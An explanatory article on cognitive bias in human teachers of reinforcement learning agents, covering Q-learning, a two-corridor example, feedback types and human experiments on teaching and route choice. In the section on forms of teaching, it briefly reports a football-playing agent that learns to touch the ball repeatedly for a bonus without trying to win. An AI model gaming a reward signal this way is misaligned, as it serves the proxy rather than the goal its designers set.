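# Cognitive bias in human teachers of artificial agents, and how to simulate it with biased advisors

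## Background: agents that learn from rewards and from teachers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward when it does well, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. This can take impractically long in a large environment, so researchers often add an advisor who watches the agent and helps it learn. Learning from both the environment's rewards and an advisor is called interactive reinforcement learning. The agent being trained is called the learner, and the advisor may be a person (a human teacher) or another program (a simulated teacher).

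People who teach artificial agents know some parts of a task better than others, have habits, and may favour one good method over another that is just as good. When preconceptions or uneven knowledge skew a teacher's advice systematically, rather than at random, the teacher has a cognitive bias, which the agent can learn along with the task. Trials with people are slow and hard to repeat, so some researchers write programs that teach with a built-in bias. Their methods rest on a few ideas from reinforcement learning, chiefly the Q-value.

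### Rewards, policies and Q-values

*Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) sets out the standard formulation. At each step the learner is in some state, a description of its situation, such as a robot's position in a building. It takes an action, the environment moves it to a new state, and a reward may follow. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may involve chance, such as going left seven times in ten.

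Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 is worth 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. The return is the sum of these discounted rewards, and the learner tries to find a policy with the highest expected return.

To get there, many learners estimate Q-values. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the Q-value of an action in a state as the return to expect from taking that action now and following a given policy from then on. A learner that knew the Q-values of the best policy would have nothing left to work out, since it could simply take the action with the highest number. It does not know them at the start, and Q-learning, one of the best-known methods, improves its guesses after every step:

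Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action the learner just took, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The sum r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action, is a new estimate of the value of a. The bracket is the difference between the new estimate and the old one, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the learner adds to the old estimate. At the end of an episode, which is one attempt at the task, there is no next action, so γ max Q(s′, a′) is zero.

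The Q-learning update assumes that the learner will take the best next action, whatever it actually does next, so Q-learning can learn from choices made by someone else, such as an advisor. Murphy notes that when Q-values are stored in a table, they converge to those of the best policy if the learning rate shrinks suitably and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. An advisor can violate the second condition by keeping the learner out of part of the environment, which leaves the learner's Q-values there uncorrected.

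### The two-corridor task

A very small task is enough to separate a teacher's preference from what the task requires. The learner starts at a fork, where it can enter the left or right corridor, and after that it can only move forward. Whichever corridor it chooses, its fourth action, counting the one at the fork, brings a reward of 1. No other action brings a reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

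We can calculate the Q-values by working backwards from the reward. The last action in a corridor earns the reward at once, so its Q-value is 1. The action before it is worth 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. (Murphy gets the same three numbers from a one-dimensional grid world with the same discount.) The action at the fork comes one step earlier, so it is worth 0.9³, or 0.729.

The left and right corridors are equivalent paths, meaning they earn the same discounted return under the task's own reward. Always going left, always going right, and tossing a coin are all optimal policies. If the right corridor were one step longer, entering it would be worth only 0.656, and the learner would have a reason to go left. Since the corridors are equivalent, a steady preference at the fork must come from either the learner's own history or its teacher.

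A learner can come to prefer the left corridor simply because its first attempts went there. Suppose that all Q-values start at zero, that α is 1, and that the first few attempts happen to go left. The first attempt sets the value of the last action to 1. Each further attempt carries value one step back towards the start, and after the fourth the learner has 0.729 for left and still 0 for right. Its estimate for left is correct, but its estimate for right is wrong because it has not tried that corridor.

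The learner's next choices depend on how it uses its Q-values. If it always took the action with the highest value, it would go left forever. Under an ε-greedy (epsilon-greedy) rule, it usually takes that action but picks at random with a small probability ε. With ε = 0.1, it enters the right corridor on one attempt in twenty, because half of the random picks go left. It needs four such visits to raise the value of going right to 0.729, which takes about eighty attempts on average.

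Softmax choice, also known as Boltzmann choice, gives every action a probability that grows with its Q-value:

P(a) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all the actions b open in that state. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly choices follow the Q-values: at zero they are random, and at a very large value the best action wins every time. Murphy writes the same rule with a temperature τ, which is 1/β. The two rules behave quite differently at the fork, as the chance of going left shows:

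| Q-values (left, right) | ε-greedy, ε = 0.1 | Softmax, β = 1 | Softmax, β = 10 | Softmax, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.729, 0.729 | 50% (tie, broken by a coin) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.739, 0.729 | 95% | 50.2% | 52.5% | 73.1% |
| 0.729, 0 | 95% | 67.5% | 99.9% | 100% |

Under the ε-greedy rule, the size of the difference between Q-values doesn't affect how often the agent picks the better action. The agent goes left just as often when left's Q-value is higher by 0.01 as when it is higher by 0.729. An advisor that uses this rule can therefore choose the same action almost every time because of a tiny difference in its Q-values, while under softmax the preference grows with the difference.

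### Forms of teaching

Najar and Chetouani mainly distinguish demonstration, which requires the teacher to perform the task, from advice, which only requires the teacher to communicate something about it.

The most direct kind of advice is a suggested action, where the teacher names the action they believe is best in the current state. In the version described in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent carries out the action and then continues learning as usual. Other systems let the agent ignore the suggestion. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2022) calls suggested actions informative advice, and points out that giving them demands a lot from people, who must know the right action in advance. A suggested action also carries more information than a yes-or-no judgment,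 since picking one action out of eight conveys three bits rather than one.

A teacher gives approval or disapproval, which the same paper calls evaluative advice, after the learner has acted. They have to recognise whether a step went well, but need not know how to solve the problem. In TAMER, a well-known example, a person watches the agent and says yes or no to its choices, and these answers act as additional reward. In COACH, people trained a virtual dog with four grades of response, from a "mild electroshock" to "treats". Teachers can also give a score, though *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports that the numbers people give are usually not optimal as rewards. Another problem is that the learner may come to pursue the approval itself when approval counts as reward. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and learns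 to touch it repeatedly without trying to win.

A demonstration is a complete run through the task for the learner to imitate, and people apparently enjoy giving demonstrations. A correction is similar, but the learner acts first and the teacher then shows or names a better action, which implies that the learner's action was wrong.

Comparisons require the least effort from the teacher, who looks at two stretches of behaviour and marks which is better. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) attributes their popularity to the common assumption that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also distinguishes judging a single instance, which it calls critique, from judging several against each other. A program then fits a reward function to the teacher's answers. The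 usual model of those answers, the Bradley-Terry model, is the softmax rule again, with the summed rewards of the two stretches in place of Q-values. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is also a standard way to fit language models to people's preferences.

These forms differ in whether they let a teacher express indifference. A teacher at the fork who thinks both corridors equally good can approve of either, and can call a comparison a draw if the interface allows it, as the definition in Metz and colleagues does. To give a suggestion or a demonstration, the teacher has to choose one corridor. A single demonstration through the left corridor is good teaching, but it would take repeated ones to indicate that the teacher prefers left.

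### Why researchers simulate the teacher

In *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021) explain why recruiting people works poorly as a routine way to study human teachers. Participants cost money, especially if the task requires expertise. Finding and training them takes time, and they must then sit with the agent while it learns. They also differ in style, knowledge, speed and accuracy, so a fair comparison of two learning methods needs a large sample. Pretests can reduce some of this variation, but some differences, including cognitive bias, are hard to detect in advance.

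Worse, the participants change during the study. They get to know the agent and the task, or they get tired and lose interest, so they teach the second agent somewhat differently from the first. Using new participants for every run would solve this, if researchers could find enough people with the right skills.

A simulated teacher can start every run in the same condition. In their demonstration, Bignold and colleagues made 36 simulated teachers and ran 100 experiments with each. Each experiment consisted of 100 attempts to get an underpowered car out of a valley, for a total of 360,000 attempts, far more than any group of volunteers would sit through. However, someone must already know at least part of the solution to give the simulated teacher its knowledge. Bignold and colleagues recommend simulated teachers for early development and indicative results, not as a replacement for people.

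Most researchers who simulate teachers want less bias in their experiments. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the purpose as "quick, bias-reduced, repeatable testing". The usual simulated teacher therefore has two settings: availability, the probability that it gives advice at a given step, and accuracy, the probability that the advice is correct. Researchers still use this approach. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) test a way of storing and reusing advice on tasks such as balancing a pole and walking a four-legged robot. Their teacher is a trained neural network that gives advice at a frequency of 0.5, with an accuracy of 1.0 or 0.9. The network may well have tendencies of its own, but no setting controls them. Metz and colleagues add random noise to their simulated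 feedback and encourage studies with people to find suitable values, since real feedback may contain various biases.

The availability and accuracy settings cannot represent an advisor's preference between equivalent paths. At the fork both suggestions are correct, so an advisor that always recommends left can have the same availability and the same perfect accuracy as one that tosses a coin. Simulated comparisons can miss the preference too. Metz and colleagues discard pairs of behaviours whose rewards are nearly equal, which is sensible if the aim is clean data, but the learner would then never see a pair with one run down each corridor.

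Bignold and colleagues (2021) proposed deliberately building cognitive bias into simulated advisors. Cognitive bias is one of the seven characteristics of human advice they list, which also include accuracy, availability, the advisor's level of knowledge and a leaning towards praise or blame. Their demonstration varied only accuracy and availability. They suggested two ways to simulate cognitive bias in a single sentence, citing an experiment in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) in which simulated teachers differed in how evenly they had explored two routes through a table-cleaning task. One way is to use a partially trained agent as the advisor, which in the two-corridor task could be an agent that has hardly ever been down the right corridor. The other is to bias the advisor's Q-values directly, for instance by changing the value for left from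 the trained 0.729 to 0.739.

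## Deciding what counts as a teacher's bias

Before researchers can measure a teacher's cognitive bias or build one into a program, they have to decide which patterns in advice count. Bignold and colleagues define cognitive bias as an advisor's preconceived thoughts about the nature of the agent, together with the knowledge the advisor has available. They add that advisors are likely to give advice about the parts of a task they know and neglect the rest. Their seven characteristics of human advice would look something like this in the two-corridor task:

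| Characteristic | Meaning | Example at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the advice fits the situation | A confused teacher sends the learner into the wall |
| Availability | Whether the advisor responds at all, and in time | The teacher is on the phone and gives no advice |
| Concept drift | The advisor and learner come to pursue different goals, or to understand the environment differently | The teacher now wants something fetched from the left corridor |
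| Reward bias | A leaning towards praise or towards criticism | The teacher praises either choice and rarely objects |
| Cognitive bias | Preconceptions about the agent, and advice that keeps to what the advisor knows | The teacher knows the left corridor better and always recommends it |
| Knowledge level | How broad or deep the advisor's knowledge is, which may change over time | The teacher knows nothing about the right corridor |
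| Latency | How long the advice takes to arrive | "Go left" arrives when the learner is already past the fork |

Cognitive bias and knowledge level overlap. Someone who knows only the left corridor has a limited knowledge level, and if they recommend left for that reason, they also have a cognitive bias. The simulations overlap too. Bignold and colleagues suggest simulating a limited knowledge level by restricting the area in which the teacher can give advice, and cognitive bias by using a partially trained agent, which also knows only part of the environment. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* uses the first method.

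It is clearer to treat uneven knowledge as a cause and cognitive bias as its effect on the advice. Advice is cognitively biased when uneven knowledge or a preconception makes it systematically favour one option. A teacher who knows nothing about the right corridor, and so makes no suggestion at the fork, has a gap in knowledge but doesn't influence which way the learner goes. Silence can influence the learner when praise counts as reward, because a teacher who praises only steps in the corridor they know makes that corridor worth more.

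### A working test

To tell systematic bias from random error, it helps to ask whether the teacher's errors persist when the learner returns to the same state and whether they have a direction.

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a teacher is biased. Suppose a building has ten forks, each with one correct turn. A careless teacher names the wrong turn a tenth of the time, at random. A mistaken teacher is always right at nine forks and always wrong at the tenth, where the correct turn is through a door they wrongly believe is locked. Both are 90% accurate if the learner visits all the forks equally often, but the careless teacher usually gives the right advice even at the tenth fork, where the mistaken teacher never does.

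A teacher who strictly alternates between left and right follows a pattern that favours neither corridor, since the learner sees both equally often. Reward bias does have a direction, towards praise or criticism, but it needn't favour either corridor because it can apply equally to every action.

It takes more than a few visits to the fork to show that a teacher is biased. A teacher who decides by tossing a coin will name the same corridor on five visits in a row one time in 16, so about six in a hundred such teachers would seem to have a firm preference. With ten visits, the chance is one in 512.

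### Five explanations for always going left

Suppose a teacher has sent the learner down the left corridor on every visit so far. The teacher may do this out of habit, or because they don't know the right-hand corridor. They may prefer the left one for a reason that the reward omits, such as quiet or safety, or think it is easier to demonstrate. Or they may have picked it each time by chance.

People readily explain the same route in different ways. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, showed people the path of someone who passed a nearby doughnut shop and ended up at one further away. Some thought he didn't know about the nearer shop, and some thought he liked the other one better. Others thought he had set out for a vegetarian café and given in to temptation on the way. Evans and colleagues warn that a program can infer the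 wrong preferences if it treats systematic deviations from the best choice, such as giving in to temptation, as random noise.

Watching the teacher at an unchanged fork for longer can rule out chance, but it can't separate the other four explanations. (There is even a proof that some biases cannot be identified from behaviour alone.) A researcher therefore has to change something about the task. A teacher with only one of the five reasons should respond as follows:

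| Reason for going left | The learner returns to the fork many times | The teacher does the task alone, with nobody to teach | The teacher has seen both corridors, and right now pays slightly more | Left stops paying, and the teacher must answer quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Left | Left | Left, unless they stop to think | Left |
| Ignorance | Left | Left | Right | Right |
| Preference | Left | Left | Left | Right |
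| Teaching choice | Left | Either | Left | Right |
| Chance | Either | Either | Right | Right |

Any two reasons differ in at least one column. Repeated visits distinguish chance from the other reasons. Having the teacher do the task alone separates a teaching choice from habit, ignorance and preference. Making the right corridor slightly better separates ignorance from both habit and preference, and removing the reward on the left separates habit from preference. Real teachers may well have several reasons at once, so their responses will fit these patterns less neatly.

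The statistician Leonard Savage suggested adding a small bonus in 1954, and Danan (2006) formalized the idea in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*. Someone who is indifferent between two options will switch for any bonus, however small, while someone who prefers one of them won't switch if the bonus is small enough. So a teacher who went left only because they knew no other way should switch once they have seen that the right corridor gives a reward of 1.01 instead of 1. A teacher who values the quiet on the left might stay until the reward on the right reached 1.2, and the point at which they switch shows how much the quiet is worth to them. A teacher who switches at 1.01 may still have a very slight preference for left, because any bonus used in practice can outweigh a small enough preference. Danan also assumes that people never choose what they like less, but mentions addiction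 as a possible exception. A strong habit could be another.

The teacher has to see the right corridor first, because people can repeat a choice for a long time without discovering a better one. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) studied travel-card records from before and after a London Underground strike in February 2014, which closed 171 of the 270 stations for at least part of two days. Some commuters kept their new route after the stations reopened, which suggests that they had not found their best route before, although they travelled every working day. The effect was stronger in areas where the Underground map distorts distances more, so missing information was probably part of the reason. It is harder to interpret the choice of commuters who went back, since they may have preferred the old route or simply been used to it. Going back is even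 less informative if both corridors are equally good, because a teacher who has just learned this has no reason to change without the bonus.

Habit is hard to demonstrate. Psychologists call an action habitual if a familiar situation triggers it even when the person no longer wants the result. To test for this, they train people to earn a reward, make the reward worthless, and see whether people keep responding for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments, run between 2011 and 2016, that failed to make people more habitual through repetition. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) trained 107 students for one or three days and then turned one of two rewards into a loss of money. The extra training made no difference, and most students adjusted to the change. Students who misunderstood the instructions about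 the loss were more likely to look habitual.

If a teacher keeps recommending left after the reward there has gone, the researcher should first check that the teacher knows this. Time pressure matters too. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite experiments in which people showed habits when they had to respond fast, but not when they had longer. A habit of going left at the fork is also more likely to come from outside the experiment, such as from always keeping left in corridors, than from an afternoon of teaching.

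### Showing a task and doing it

People choose differently among routes when they mean to teach. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2026), in *Showing versus Doing*, a paper first presented in 2016, model this in two steps. The learner sees a path and works out how likely each possible goal is, on the assumption that the teacher is simply doing the task and follows the softmax rule. The teacher anticipates this and favours paths that would lead the learner to the right goal:

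P(path shown | goal) = P(goal | path)^α / Σ P(goal | path′)^α

The sum runs over all the paths the teacher could show. Here α measures how hard the teacher tries to be clear and is not a learning rate. The teacher chooses a path at random when α is zero and always chooses the clearest one when α is very large.

This can make a teacher strongly favor one of two equivalent paths, even if they know both perfectly well and like them equally. Suppose the right corridor also contains a charging point, and that someone heading for it would enter by that corridor half the time and use a back door otherwise. The learner sees only the choice at the fork, and initially considers the reward and the charging point equally likely goals. A person who is just collecting the reward takes each corridor half the time. If they go left, the learner can be certain that they want the reward, but if they go right,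 the probability is only 50%. A teacher with α = 1 therefore goes left two times in three, and one with α = 5 goes left 97% of the time.

Ho and colleagues tested the idea with 60 online participants, who moved around a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the correct goal. The other group, the demonstrators, earned a bonus that depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. For two of the goals, the researchers counted how often participants arrived from the side that best ruled out the alternatives. Demonstrators did so on an average of 1.82 of three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group, even though reaching the goal would have been enough to reveal it. Demonstrators also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

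In *Communication in Action* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2020), people who knew that a partner would learn from them appeared to adapt their behaviour to teach, rather than simply behave more erratically because someone was watching. The 58 participants crossed a grid where they lost points for stepping on tiles of some colours, and those who were demonstrating visited a greater variety of safe colours. A model in which people plan only for points explained the other group's behaviour well enough, but a model in which they also plan for the observer's beliefs fitted the demonstrators much better. The paper adds that if the learner only needs to repeat the same task, the best demonstration is just to do it. A teacher at the fork therefore has a reason to demonstrate differently only if the learner must work something out from what it sees, such as which goal to pursue elsewhere.

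Teachers can also be wrong about what helps a learner. Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, asked people to pick the most informative routes to show a robot. The program drew the best route from whichever square they clicked, so they could only make mistakes in choosing what to show. Without guidance, 5 out of 40 people chose optimally. Another 40 read a short explanation that a path teaches more when the alternatives near it are also good, and 17 of them chose optimally. One common mistake was assuming that the longest path was the most informative. Teachers also differ in their approach. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, found that people teaching a robot a simple concept used three distinct strategies, one of which fits the principle of starting with easy examples.

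A deliberate teaching choice is a cognitive bias only when it rests on a false preconception, such as a belief that the robot can't turn right reliably. Ignorance is a clearer case, and so is a habit based on an assumption carried over from another setting. A preference for quiet is not a bias under this definition. If quiet matters, the reward is incomplete, and a learner that copies the teacher does better than one that chooses at random.

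### Equal, nearly equal and unequal paths

Another approach is to ask whether the teacher's choices reduce expected return. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person as a planner, a rule that turns each possible reward function into a policy. The person is irrational if, for at least one reward function, that policy has a lower expected return than the best policy. Entering either corridor is worth 0.729, so preferring one of them doesn't reduce expected return and is not irrational.

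The words "at least one" matter because two teachers can both go left at this fork for different reasons. One goes left only to break the tie and would go right if the reward there were higher, so that teacher is rational by this definition. The other would go left whatever the rewards were, so that teacher is not rational. The definition also leaves out some biases that researchers want to simulate, since a teacher can have a cognitive bias that doesn't reduce the task reward.

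When the paths are exactly equal, always going left does no harm at first, but it leaves the learner badly prepared if the left corridor closes. Combining advice from several people can also cause problems, as an example of Danan's suggests. If one teacher prefers right and another is indifferent but happens to say left, a learner that treats both answers as preferences will see a disagreement, even though going right would suit both teachers.

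When two corridors are nearly equal, a teacher who always says left causes a small loss each time. If the right corridor gives a reward of 1.01, entering it is worth 0.736, and the learner loses about 1% by going left. That loss is easy to miss in experimental results, and the teacher could reasonably call the corridors equal. But over twenty such forks in a row, the loss would grow to about 18%.

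If the left corridor is one step longer than the right, going left loses 10% of the return, and with two extra steps it loses 19%. Advice to go left is then wrong, so it lowers the teacher's accuracy, and the usual measurements can detect it.

Whether a longer path is worse depends on the reward and the discount. With no discounting (γ = 1) and no penalty per step, a ten-step corridor yields the same return as a four-step one, and any detour that still reaches the reward is equivalent to the direct path. When Ho and colleagues had people demonstrate which coloured tiles were safe, some looped back and forth between safe colours. They lost no points by looping because steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. In the two-corridor task, where γ is 0.9, a single loop of two extra steps would reduce the return by 19%.

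## Measuring the biases of human teachers

Researchers have mostly studied teaching and route choice separately. In teaching experiments, people train an artificial agent while researchers record how often they respond, how accurate they are, and what they seem to expect of the learner. In route experiments, people choose between paths of equal length, but they are planning or making their own trip, not teaching. The route experiments come closest to measuring a preference between equivalent paths, but applying their results to a teacher at the fork is an assumption.

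### Praise and hints

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated robot in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake, and all but one succeeded. Sophie used Q-learning, and the task had about 10,000 states. The teachers could not control the robot or tell it what to do, but they could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time, and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. They earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could bake alone by the end.

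On average, 69.8% of the teachers' rewards were positive. Since an accurate teacher also gives more praise as the learner improves, the researchers checked the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Most people already praised more than they criticised. Some said they thought this would help the robot learn better. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that others may have stopped criticising because a Q-learner doesn't visibly react to criticism.

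Many teachers also used rewards as hints about what to do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. The agent hadn't yet done anything with the object, so the reward only makes sense as a suggestion to pick it up. The algorithm couldn't interpret it that way and reinforced the agent's previous action instead. A simulated teacher that only judges past actions doesn't reproduce this behaviour.

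The teachers also changed how they gave feedback during the session. They gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall. In interviews, people said they gave more feedback once they realised it was working. Many tried attaching rewards to objects, which the algorithm ignored, and stopped when this seemed to make no difference. A simulated teacher with fixed availability can't reproduce either change.

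### Accuracy and late advice

Bignold and colleagues measured accuracy and availability in their 2022 trial with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning. The task was again to get the underpowered car out of the valley. The researchers told everyone the solution beforehand, which is to rock the car back and forth to build up speed. Ten students then approved or disapproved of the car's last action, and the other ten suggested its next one, left or right. Students had half a second per step to press a key, but they could adjust this limit.

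In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, the evaluations were 48.5% accurate and came at 26.9% of steps, while the suggested actions were 94.9% accurate and came at 47.3% of steps. The difference in accuracy is far too large to be chance. The difference in availability is less certain because, with ten people in each group, it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.11).

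People who had just heard the solution evaluated the car's actions about as accurately as a coin toss. Bignold and colleagues think the main reason is latency. If someone presses the key slightly too late, the judgment applies to the car's next action, and an untrained learner has probably done something different by then. A late suggestion usually does no harm, because the car should keep accelerating in the same direction for many steps. Errors in suggested actions were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the correct action changes, which fits this explanation.

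The students were also generous, with 66.2% of their evaluations positive and no student below 57%. This generosity could produce a similar accuracy without any delay. If a learner chose evenly among three actions, one of which was correct, someone who paid no attention and pressed "yes" 66% of the time would be right 45% of the time. A simulated teacher with an accuracy of 48% could therefore represent someone who is late, generous or inattentive, and each would affect a learner differently.

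*Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* uses the measured values for its "realistic" simulated teachers and halves them for its "pessimistic" ones, which gives the pessimistic teachers an accuracy of 24% for evaluations. Random guessing would get about half of yes-or-no evaluations right, so a learner would do better to believe the opposite of what these teachers say. Nothing in the trial suggests that people teach like this.

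The accuracy figures also cannot show a preference for one direction when the car is standing still, because the researchers' optimal policy allows either direction then.

### Expecting a short-sighted learner

People seem to teach as if the learner cared only about immediate rewards. In *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2021), Chuang, Zhang and colleagues had 305 people train artificial dogs. Each dog stood on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end, and the teacher had to get it to head for the door from every tile. The dog started on the tile next to the door and returned to that tile whenever it went through. To teach it about the far tiles, people first had to coax it away from the door and then teach it to head back.

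Each person taught three dogs of the same type, with a limit of 40 steps per dog. Most types were Q-learners that differed only in their discount factor γ. There was also an "action-signalling" dog, which treated each reward purely as a comment on whether the last action was right. The researchers proved that an ideal teacher would find all of them equally easy, but the participants did not:

| Type of dog | Trained successfully | Average steps when successful |
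|---|---|---|
| Q-learner, γ = 0 | 56.1% | 18.3 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.1 | 51.5% | 18.9 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.45 | 42.1% | 18.5 |
| Q-learner, γ = 0.9 | 28.4% | 17.2 |
| Action-signalling | 35.4% | 17.6 |
| Any type, with an ideal teacher | 100% | 11 |

A far-sighted learner can confuse a teacher. For example, with the tiles numbered from the left, the dog might already have a Q-value of 1 for stepping left from tile 3. Suppose it then steps left from tile 4 to tile 3 for the first time, and the teacher punishes it with −0.5. If the learning rate is 1 and γ is 0.9, the new Q-value of that step is −0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.4. The punished step has gone up in value because it leads to a tile from which the dog expects a reward. With γ = 0, the Q-value would be −0.5, as the teacher presumably intended.

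Participants could see the dog's Q-values and how they would change as the participant moved the feedback slider, so missing information is unlikely to explain the poor results. However, success rates are only indirect evidence of what people believe about a learner. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that a dog with γ = 0 may simply be easier to predict.

They also point out a conflict with a 2019 experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which people found an action-signalling learner much easier to teach than a standard Q-learner. In the newer experiment, the Q-learner with γ = 0 was easier to teach than the action-signalling dog. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, since the 2019 experiment tried only one setting of the Q-learner, and people in the newer experiment did slightly, though not significantly, worse with γ = 0.9 than with the action-signalling dog. The tasks also differed.

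### Changing standards

People can also score the same behaviour differently at different times. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) analysed existing data from 50 people who had given continuous scores between −1 and 1 while watching agents learn bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, for five or ten minutes per game. Ji and Chen used a neural network to find pairs of similar-looking moments at least 100 time steps apart. Some pairs looked nearly identical but had received very different scores. The pattern was less obvious in bowling, the shortest and simplest of the three games.

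Ji and Chen think evaluators come to expect more. Early on, evaluators may praise an agent for exploring at all, and later they may criticise it for exploring when it should be heading for the treasure. The evidence consists of plots and example images and doesn't include a measure of how inconsistent people were, so it gives no value to use in a simulation. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, because searching a corner a second time looks the same as searching it the first time but is less useful.

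Scores seem more consistent over a few seconds than over a whole session. Ji and Chen turned scores into comparisons between moments in the same window of ten scores, or five seconds, and treated scores that differed by less than 5% of the range as ties. Agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on comparisons from the whole session.

A rising standard can create a preference between equivalent paths even if the teacher has none. Suppose the learner tries the left corridor early on, when the teacher is easily pleased, and reaches the right corridor later. The teacher may then praise the left corridor and criticise the right one for the same performance. Random noise in the scores would tend to average out over many visits, but this difference would persist if the learner stopped taking the right corridor.

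### Choosing between identical options

People favor certain positions when choosing among otherwise identical options. Christenfeld (1995), in *Choices from Identical Options*, found that when a supermarket stocked four rows of the same product, 71% of purchases came from the middle two. People also avoided the ends when choosing a bathroom stall or marking a box on a questionnaire. When choosing among routes with the same length and number of turns, however, they avoided the middle ones and most often took the last. This held in mazes, on maps and on foot around a campus.

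Both patterns could affect a teacher. Someone who picks a suggested action from a row of four buttons may favour the middle ones because of their position, and researchers would have to shuffle the buttons to rule this out. Someone who guides a robot past several equivalent turnings may tell it to go straight on until the last one. On the way back, a different turning comes last, so this teacher would recommend a different path in each direction. A simulation that gives a fixed bonus to one path would mispredict the teacher's advice for the return trip.

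Bailenson, Shum and Uttal (2000), in *The initial segment strategy*, argue that people pay too much attention to how a route begins. In one experiment, 20 students chose between two routes of equal length on a map, and took the one with a single turn 80% of the time. In another, both routes had the same shape, but one was rotated so that its straight part came first instead of last. The 23 students chose the straight start 64% of the time overall, and 75% of the time in the first half of the experiment, before the researchers swapped the start and destination. They showed no clear preference for the left route (47% of trials) or the right (53%).

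Time pressure made the effect stronger. Bailenson and colleagues showed 60 students maps with one short route and two much longer routes of equal length, one with a straight start and one with a winding start. When the map disappeared after three quarters of a second, students who hadn't been told to find the shortest route chose the long route with the straight start 37% of the time. With unlimited time, they chose it only 8% of the time. Telling students to look for the shortest route reduced the share under time pressure to 17%, the same as for the long route with the winding start. A teacher who has half a second to respond, as in the car experiment, may be under similar pressure.

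In *Strategies for Selecting Routes through Real-World Environments*, Brunyé, Collier and colleagues (2015) compared how a straight start, terrain and compass direction influence people's choice of route. They drew pairs of equally long routes on 320 satellite images and asked 100 people to click on the better route in each pair. Depending on the layout, people chose the flatter route 60% to 63% of the time and the one with a straight start 58% to 67% of the time. They chose southern routes only 49% to 52% of the time, although earlier experiments had found a preference for them.

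The effects of terrain and a straight start added together. When the start lay directly east or west of the destination, people chose the southern route 73% of the time if it was flat with a straight start, but only 20% of the time if it was hilly with a winding start. A simulated teacher could therefore have a separate setting for each feature. Hills take time and energy to climb, so a teacher who avoids them may be responding to something that the reward leaves out, whereas a straight start only makes the route easier to plan.

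### What people did before and what comes next

A preference between two paths can also come from where the person expects to go next. The Psychonomic Society's *Stepping right when your next destination is straight ahead* describes an experiment in which people chose between two identical routes for the first part of a walk, then went on to a second destination. They took the left route 80% of the time when that destination was on the left, and the right route 70% of the time when it was on the right. They split evenly when it was in the middle. A teacher who expects the learner to continue to a charger on the left might likewise send it down the left corridor, even if the task ends at the reward.

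Past tasks also affect the routes people choose. In *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, Tomov, Yagati and colleagues (2020) taught 87 people to navigate an imaginary subway network with ten stops. During training, people repeatedly travelled from stop 1 to stop 3, from 4 to 6 and from 10 to 7. They also made random trips, so that they would learn the network rather than just a few routes. The researchers then asked everyone to travel from stop 6 to stop 1. Two paths were equally long, and more people set off through stop 5 than through stop 7.

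Tomov and colleagues had predicted this. In their model, people group the stops that belong to the same trips and plan from group to group. The training trips favour the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10. The route through stop 5 crosses between groups once, while the route through stop 7 crosses twice.

A similar effect appeared when people could see the whole network, so it can't be explained only by participants being unaware of the other path. Giving a teacher complete information would therefore not necessarily remove a bias that comes from uneven experience. A teacher who has often used part of the left corridor for other errands might recommend it even when looking at a map of both corridors.

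### From travellers to teachers

Most of the route experiments used maps, and people may behave differently when they have to walk. Brunyé and colleagues call for more research on this. In *Road Climbing*, however, Shum, Bailenson and colleagues (1998) found that people walking around a campus often chose the route that looked most attractive at the start.

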